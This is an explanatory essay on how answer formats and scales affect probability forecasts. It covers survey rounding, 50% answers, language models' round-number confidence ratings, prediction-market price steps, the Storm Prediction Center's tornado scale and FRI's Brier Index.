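If people construct their answers when asked, organizers need to know which formats lead to better ones. They can test this on risks with known frequencies, but not on extinction. Karger suggests using different formats to ask people for the chance of dying from lightning or a falling fridge, then comparing their answers with the data. This avoids the long wait for outcomes. Checking a probability of 1 in 300,000 from a forecasting record would take about 900,000 independent questions with no event, but mortality statistics already contain the millions of cases needed.

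Karger tried this on Luisa Rodriguez during the interview. He asked for the chance that a person in the US would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He then told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that lightning deaths had become rare and that sting allergies were probably more common, and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the right answer at around 1 in 50,000, so her estimate went from at least 20 times too low to within a factor of 1.4.

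One guess proves nothing, as Karger acknowledges, but it shows that an example can do more than pull people towards a small number. Rodriguez raised her guess above the example because lightning gave her something to reason from: like the risk she was estimating, it is a rare accident that kills people outdoors. Lightning tells people much less about whether AI will cause human extinction, so an example that improves estimates of outdoor accidents may only lower estimates of extinction.

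The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) was running a larger experiment on low and middling probabilities, led by Pavel Atanasov. By September 2024 it had collected forecasts from a few hundred people, and some formats were giving more accurate answers than others. Karger gave no figures, did not say which formats these were and warned that the result might not last. He also didn't know whether people did better when they thought for a long time or answered quickly. In 2025 FRI listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its forthcoming work.

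A reader of FRI's plans suggested asking people to choose an order of magnitude first, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then a probability within that range. The reader also suggested showing people what their answers imply. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% from all biological causes and 0.8% from natural pandemics is attributing 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and might want to change one of the numbers. This check can expose inconsistent answers, but it would miss a set of answers that are all a thousand times too high.

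The same reader thought that people who mix up 0.001% and 0.000001% would mostly answer too high, because they rarely think about one-in-a-hundred-million events. That is plausible when people answer in percentages, but the XPT's second format suggests that the direction of the error can change with the question.

A format that improves forecasts of lightning deaths may not improve forecasts of extinction from AI, because lightning deaths have a past frequency and extinction from AI doesn't. Karger proposes testing formats in stages, on questions that fall between the two. One example is the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now, which has a base rate but also depends on how technology changes. Forecasts of AI benchmarks could be another stage. But the further a question is from any base rate, the fewer outcomes there will be to show whether a format still helps.

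### What a surveyor of AI experts can infer

On a coarse scale, some low answers may be too high because the scale has no small nonzero option. Suppose 100 experts all believe that an AI milestone has a 0.5% chance. On a tenths scale, those who take 0% to mean "impossible" will answer 10%. If 30 of them do and the other 70 answer 0%, the average is 3%, six times their actual estimate, and the median is 0%.

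A box for "1 in X" would let all 100 respondents write 1 in 200. It would also let them write 1 in 10 million if the survey had just shown them that number. A surveyor who gets very small answers from such a box therefore needs other evidence that they are accurate. A published result should include the examples and exact wording along with the median. The usual confidence interval can't replace these details because it accounts only for the chance of having sampled different people.

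The simplest precaution is to give different formats to random halves of the sample. Karger recommends a similar check for the gap between experts and superforecasters, testing whether a conclusion changes when 0.3% replaces 3%. If both halves of a survey support the same decision, the surveyor need not worry about the format for that decision. If one half answers 2% and the other 1 in 30 million, averaging them would hide the disagreement. Asking each half about a few known risks, in the same format it used for AI, would help show which half handles small numbers better, though not which is right about AI.

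Estimates of extinction risk may be unusually sensitive to the answer format. Experts forecasting a benchmark score can reason from earlier scores, so their answers may vary less between formats. Both formats are also familiar for probabilities near 50%. For the most remote risks, researchers may learn more by asking which of two events is more likely, and by how much. Changing the format lowered the graduates' estimates of extinction risk by a factor of more than half a million, but AI's share of the total only rose from 40% to 50%.

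## How forecasters, surveys and platforms choose a scale

Most answers are multiples of ten even in surveys that allow any whole percentage, so a 101-point scale can still produce data that are mostly in tenths. Survey designers and platforms also restrict answers, for example by setting a lowest permitted value or by asking for a year instead of a probability.

### What people do when they can choose

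The Health and Retirement Study has asked Americans aged 50 and over for probabilities since 1992. Its questions cover their own lives, such as whether they will reach 75, and the wider economy. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) found strong evidence of rounding in the answers, with some people rounding much more than others. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018; journal version 2022) examined seven waves of the survey from 2002 to 2014, with an average of 107 answers per person.

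One of the questions resembles a forecast of an AI milestone, because it concerns a public event with a deadline. It asks for the chance that the US will have an economic depression within ten years. The roughly 50,000 responses were:

| Answer | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.4% |
| 0% or 100% | 14.8% |
| Another multiple of ten | 39.8% |
| 25% or 75% | 8.3% |
| Another multiple of five | 5.5% |
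| Any other number | 1.2% |
| No answer | 6.9% |

Of the people who gave a number, 84% gave one on the tenths scale. Forecasting tournaments attract people who round less, and only about half of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts were multiples of 10%. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a 2015 finding by Mellers and colleagues that superforecasters were the group most likely to use single percentage points.

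People also round less near the ends of the scale. Giustinelli and colleagues found that about half of respondents gave finer answers below 25% and above 75% than in between, while about 5% did the reverse. On the depression question, excluding answers of 0%, 50% and 100%, about 4% of answers in the outer parts of the scale were not multiples of five, compared with under 1% in the middle, so the pattern isn't just a result of more answers falling near the ends.

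People give their most finely graded answers about unlikely events. When the survey asked for the chance of paying more than $8,000 in medical expenses over the next year, 7% of responses were numbers such as 1% or 2%. This suggests that many people, when free to choose, use a scale a little like the arcsine one, with smaller steps towards 0% and 100%. But 26% of responses to the same question were exactly 0% or 100%, and the log score gives such answers an infinite penalty if they turn out wrong.

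#### What a rounded answer stands for

Manski and Molinari suggested treating each answer as a range and estimating its width from the person's other answers. Giustinelli and colleagues refined this by treating the middle and the ends of the scale separately. Suppose someone answers four questions about personal finances with 5%, 85%, 30% and 60%. Giustinelli and colleagues would infer that this person rounds to the nearest five near the ends and to the nearest ten in the middle. The 30% could then mean anything from 25% to 35%, and the 5% anything from 2.5% to 7.5%. The range around 5% covers fewer percentage points, but the odds at its top are about three times the odds at its bottom, compared with 1.6 times for the range around 30%.

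Rounding matters for surveys of AI risk, where 5% is a common answer. If most people who say 5% round to the nearest five, the survey can't distinguish a typical belief of 3% from one of 7%.

The method needs many answers from each person, more than a short survey of AI experts will collect. It also works only if people's rounding habits are stable, and the evidence for that is fairly good. Giustinelli and colleagues sorted people into seven categories by how finely they answered, and about 80% stayed in the same category or moved to a neighboring one from one survey wave to the next. Better-educated people rounded less, and so did people who scored higher on cognitive tests.

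We can't tell from the answers alone why people round. Manski and Molinari proposed that people may round to simplify communication or to signal that they only partly know what they think. A surveyor would want to treat these cases differently, because someone who believes 34% and says 30% for convenience could give the more exact figure if asked, while someone with only a vague idea couldn't.

### Does 50% mean "I don't know"?

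Researchers have long been uneasy about how many people answer 50%. Gouret (2015) calls the number of such answers embarrassing and seemingly inappropriate. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) suggested that some people say 50% because they have no idea, much as they might say "it's fifty-fifty" in conversation.

If they are right, those answers could badly distort an average. Suppose 80 experts give an AI milestone a 1% chance, and another 20 say 50% because they don't know. The median is 1%, but the average is 10.8%, which isn't close to anyone's answer.

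The share of 50% answers varies widely by question. In the Health and Retirement Study, it was 34% for whether the stock market would rise over the next year, but only 2% for whether the respondent would receive $2,500 from other people over the next ten years. So people don't answer 50% whenever a question is hard. But 50% is a reasonable forecast for the stock market, so the 34% doesn't show that those respondents felt they didn't know.

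It is better to ask people whether they rounded their answers. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities*, describe questions they added to the survey's 2016 wave, mainly about the chance of developing dementia. After people gave a percentage as usual, the interviewer asked whether it was exact or rounded. Those who had rounded could then replace it with an exact number or a range.

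Nearly half of the respondents gave a range for their chance of dementia, but people whose first answer was 0%, 50% or 100% were no vaguer than anyone else. This is evidence against treating every 50% as "I don't know", at least for a question about the respondent's own health. AI milestones are less familiar, so the result might not apply to them. Researchers could easily test this by adding the same follow-up questions to an AI survey.

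The median range was 20 percentage points wide, twice the gap between neighboring tenths, so for many of these people the tenths scale was already finer than their beliefs. People who ended up with a very small exact probability in the follow-up had tended to give a larger one at first. Giustinelli and colleagues take the later answer to be more accurate, which implies that the usual format overstates small probabilities. But some of the difference may be noise. If both answers contain random errors, people whose second answer is unusually low will tend to have given a higher one the first time.

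### Language models and round numbers

Language models also round when they report their confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and asked them to follow each answer with their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its responses. The most common number was always 90, 95 or 100.

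The probabilities on these favorites were also too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of the questions but was right on only 79% of those, which means an infinite log score on about one in five of them.

Dai and Wang then changed the scale. They measured how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to what its accuracy on the questions would lead one to expect, so that 1 is the benchmark and higher is better:

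| Scale offered | Equivalent step | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 20 points | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 0 to 10 | 10 points | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 20 | 5 points | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 0 to 50 | 2 points | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 0 to 100 | 1 point | 0.92 | 0.74 |

All the models did best on the 0-to-20 scale. The 0-to-10 scale, which is equivalent to the tenths scale, was only slightly worse than the scale with 101 values.

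These results don't establish that a model's forecasts should come in steps of five. The measure sorts responses into two groups, above and below a cutoff of 90% or 95%, so it can't show whether a model could make several useful distinctions beyond the cutoff. Changing the scale also changes which responses fall on each side. On the 0-to-10 scale, for example, only a 10 is above 90%. Reporting confidence in a quiz answer is also a different task from forecasting an event.

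Dai and Wang suspect that the models' habit of producing certain numbers is at least partly responsible. The models still had favorite numbers on strange scales such as 0 to 73. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' answers stayed near the top instead of spreading out. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), models that gave investment advice showed a similar habit. Without web search, 89–100% of the percentages in their portfolios were multiples of five. With web search, the share fell to 63–69% for the GPT-5.4 models but barely changed for the older GPT-4o.

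But the models don't use round numbers in every setting. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) covers models that were asked to pick a number. Those trained to follow instructions avoided round numbers, and almost never chose a multiple of ten when the range went up to 100. Models without that training didn't avoid them. So the rounding seems to depend on what the number is for. People probably also use different numbers when asked for a random number than when asked for a probability, and the models may have learned both habits from human writing.

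Some developers of forecasting systems use prompts to influence which probabilities their models report. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt with an instruction not to favor round numbers unnecessarily. This could easily change a forecast from 35% to 37% with no new information about the event. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) includes instructions for forecasting agents to be granular, but its example is distinguishing 0.6 from 0.7, which the tenths scale already allows. The instructions also forbid 0 and 1 unless the outcome is impossible or certain, on the grounds that the scoring rule penalizes confident errors most heavily.

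*Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) averages the numbers a model might write, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to writing it. If a model is 60% likely to write "10%" and 40% likely to write "15%", the forecast is 12%. Lewis recommended the same calculation for a person torn between two round numbers. The spread of the candidates, about 2.4 points here, gives a rough measure of the model's uncertainty. The average can also fall between whole percentages. A model that is 90% likely to write "0%" and 10% likely to write "1%" gets a forecast of 0.1%, but only the model's record could show whether events with that forecast happen about once in 1,000 times.

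### Ten beans on a plate

Some surveys deliberately restrict answers to tenths. In *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries*, interviewers in India gave each person ten beans and asked them to show how likely an event was by putting some on a plate. The designers knew this forced people to round to the nearest 10%, but accepted it because beans take less mental effort than percentages. Even with beans, the interviewers had to begin with some training on the idea of probability.

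An empty plate meant the person was sure the event wouldn't happen, and one bean meant a 10% chance. Someone who thought the chance was 3% had to choose between those two answers. A survey described in *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours* used ten peanuts and let people split one in half, so they could answer in steps of five percentage points, and the lowest answer above zero was 5%.

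The beans suit a question about whether an elderly person will survive to a given age, since the answer is rarely close to zero. They would be far too coarse for the chance of human extinction, which may be very small. A survey that gives AI experts eleven boxes to tick also gives up precision to make answering easier, but experts benefit less because they find percentages easy.

### A probability by a date, or a date for a probability

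A survey can ask how likely an AI milestone is by a given year, or by what year the milestone reaches a given probability. The choice determines which part of the probability scale people have to think about.

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences, gives some respondents a set of dates and asks for probabilities, and gives others the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and asks for dates. The two formats should produce consistent forecasts, but the answers of respondents given dates have tended to imply that milestones will arrive later than the answers of those given probabilities.

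FRI's LEAP panel has also used both. The Millennium Prize question in its second wave asked for probabilities by 2027, 2030 and 2040. For a question in its fifth wave, in February 2026, FRI reported the years when forecasters expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, FRI's benchmark for comparing AI forecasts with human ones. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the medians as 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

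Asking for years keeps answers away from the tails of the probability scale, so respondents don't have to decide between 1% and 0.1%. Most people find a year easier to picture than a very small probability. Asking for years also avoids a floor at 0%, since a respondent who thinks a milestone is remote can name a distant year.

An analyst who needs the unrecorded tails, however, has to fill them in. Suppose an expert gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving within four years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of arrival in the first year is 2.6%. If the risk starts at zero and rises steadily, the chance is 0.7%. Both figures fit the expert's answer. Which one appears in the results depends on the curve the analyst draws through the expert's points, and the expert may never see that curve.

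A single year can leave out important parts of a forecast, as Mayland's forecasts for the Millennium problems show (2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040). If he had been asked only for the year at which the chance reached 50%, he would presumably have named one in the early 2030s, and his answer would have omitted the 2%, his most carefully reasoned number.

Respondents also can't use a median year to express doubt that a milestone will ever arrive. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that it ever will has no median year to give. If the survey requires one, they may write 2100 or 2500, and nobody will be able to tell whether that year is a forecast or a placeholder.

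A survey mainly about typical arrival dates loses little by asking respondents for years. But if the survey is meant to inform whether to prepare for an unexpectedly early arrival, it should ask directly for the probability of arrival by an early date, in a format that allows small probabilities.

### Platforms and markets

Metaculus and Good Judgment Open both collect probabilities directly, but they treat the ends of the scale differently. Metaculus uses a log score, which requires some limit, and accepts forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%. A forecaster can enter 0.5% or 0.1% but not 0.01%. The XPT superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030, one in a million, would have to be entered as one in a thousand.

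Good Judgment Open takes whole percentages and uses the Brier score. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 0.4% chance must enter 0% or 1%, but this hardly matters, because reporting 0% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.000016. Each site's scale roughly suits its scoring rule.

On prediction markets, the size of the price steps sets the scale. On sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, a "yes" share pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that a price of X cents implies a probability of X%. A market that trades only in whole cents, as Kalshi's originally did, can't show a price between 0 and 1 cent. Polymarket normally uses one-cent steps too, but it switches to tenths of a cent when a price falls below 4 cents or rises above 96, so its scale is finer near the ends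 and its lowest price is 0.1 cents.

A smaller price step doesn't guarantee a more accurate probability. Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 0.1% chance of happening within four years, but "yes" trades at 1 cent. A trader can bet against the event by buying "no" at 99 cents. On average it will pay 99.9 cents, a gain of 0.9% over four years, or about 0.2% a year before any fees. Most people could earn more in a savings account, so the price can stay at 1 cent even though everyone thinks the probability is 0.1%.

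The problem is worst for forecasts of rare AI events, because those tend to have distant deadlines. In a market that closes next week, the same 0.9% would be an excellent return, and traders would have a good reason to push the price down. A price of 1% in a market with a distant deadline is therefore better read as "about 1% or less" than as an estimate of 1%.

### A scale for tornadoes

The US Storm Prediction Center shows how an organization that forecasts rare events every day has divided up the scale. Its outlook maps give the probability of a tornado within 25 miles of any point, and they use only seven values:

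| Value | Step from the one below | Odds compared with the one below |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | | |
| 5% | 3 points | 2.6 times |
| 10% | 5 points | 2.1 times |
| 15% | 5 points | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 15 points | 2.4 times |
| 45% | 15 points | 1.9 times |
| 60% | 15 points | 1.8 times |

Each step on the tornado scale roughly doubles the odds, so the steps are much closer to equal in log odds than in probability. This suits tornadoes because the risk at any one place is tiny on most days, and forecasts of 45% or 60% are rare. If the scale used tenths, nearly all the maps would be blank, and an emergency manager who wanted extra staff at 5% but not at 2% could not tell the two apart.

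The scale still stops at 2%. A place outside the lowest contour could have a 1% chance or a 0.01% chance, and the map would look the same. Any probability between 15% and 30%, such as 22%, appears only as part of the area between those two contours.

An AI tournament could copy the Center's spacing but would lack the evidence behind it. The Center makes forecasts for the whole country every day and learns within hours where tornadoes occurred. Forecasts for nearby places aren't independent, because they share the same storms, but over the years they still provide a far larger record of 2% and 5% forecasts than anyone has for AI milestones. Rejecting a probability of 2% as too high takes 149 independent questions with no event. The Center can collect the equivalent from its ordinary work, while an AI tournament might need decades.

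### The Brier Index

Scores have scales too. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute changed how it reports accuracy on ForecastBench. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, explain that the Brier score is in squared units, which few people can picture, and that lower scores are better, which decision-makers find confusing. The new measure is

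Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

On this index, a perfect forecaster gets 100%, someone who always says 50% gets 50%, and someone who is certain and wrong every time gets 0%. When FRI introduced the index, it converted the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.086 to 70.6% and the best AI systems' 0.103 to 67.9%. A forecaster who gives a probability of 70.6% to everything that happens and 29.4% to everything that doesn't would score 70.6%, so the figure is not the share of forecasts that were right.

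The square root keeps the forecasters in the same order, because a lower Brier score always gives a higher index, but it changes the distances between their scores. Kučinskas and colleagues extended a straight line through the best AI scores to estimate when AI would match the superforecasters. For the same forecasts, the line reached the superforecasters' score in March 2027 with the Brier score and in May 2027 with the index. The researchers say they have no strong evidence about which line is better.

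Distances also shift because ForecastBench adjusts its scores for question difficulty. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months, although they had made no new forecasts. The index fell because the reference value in the adjustment had moved, so index values from different dates are not comparable.

#### Does the index reward honesty?

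The index isn't strictly proper. Kučinskas and colleagues say it is, because it always moves in the opposite direction to the Brier score, but a reader of their post rightly questioned this. On a single question, the index is just the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is the linear score again and rewards exaggeration. Taking a square root preserves the order of actual scores but not of expected ones.

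The incentive to misreport nearly vanishes when the index covers many questions. By a rough calculation, on a set of 100 independent questions with an expected Brier score of 0.086, a forecaster who believes 10% would get the best expected index by reporting about 9.6%. With 1,000 questions, the difference would be a tenth as large. Forecasters are unlikely to bother with such small adjustments, but an organizer shouldn't use the index to reward people for a handful of forecasts.

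#### One percent against a tenth of a percent

The index can make tail forecasts look more important than they do under the Brier score. Suppose one forecaster says 1% on each of 100 questions and another says 0.1%:

| | 1% each time | 0.1% each time |
|---|---|---|
| No event: Brier score | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| No event: Brier Index | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| No event: log score | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| One event: Brier score | 0.00990 | 0.00998 |
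| One event: Brier Index | 90.05% | 90.01% |
| One event: log score | 0.056 | 0.070 |

If none of the events happens, the index shows a fairly large gap of 0.9 points, but only because both forecasters have nearly perfect scores, where the square root magnifies small differences. If one event happens, their ranking reverses and the gap shrinks to 0.04 points. The ranking also reverses under the log score, but there the 0.1% forecaster's average is 25% worse.

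On an ordinary mix of questions, the gap in the index between forecasts of 1% and 0.1% almost disappears. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, so the benchmark scores many forecasts of very likely or very unlikely events. Suppose half of a forecaster's questions are about events with a true chance of 0.1%, and the forecaster says 1% for all of them. Overstating those chances tenfold would lower an index of 70.6% by about 0.007 points on average. When FRI introduced the index, the gap between the superforecasters and the best AI systems was 2.7 points, nearly 400 times as large. A developer trying to climb the leaderboard would have almost no reason to teach a model the difference between 1% and 0.1%.
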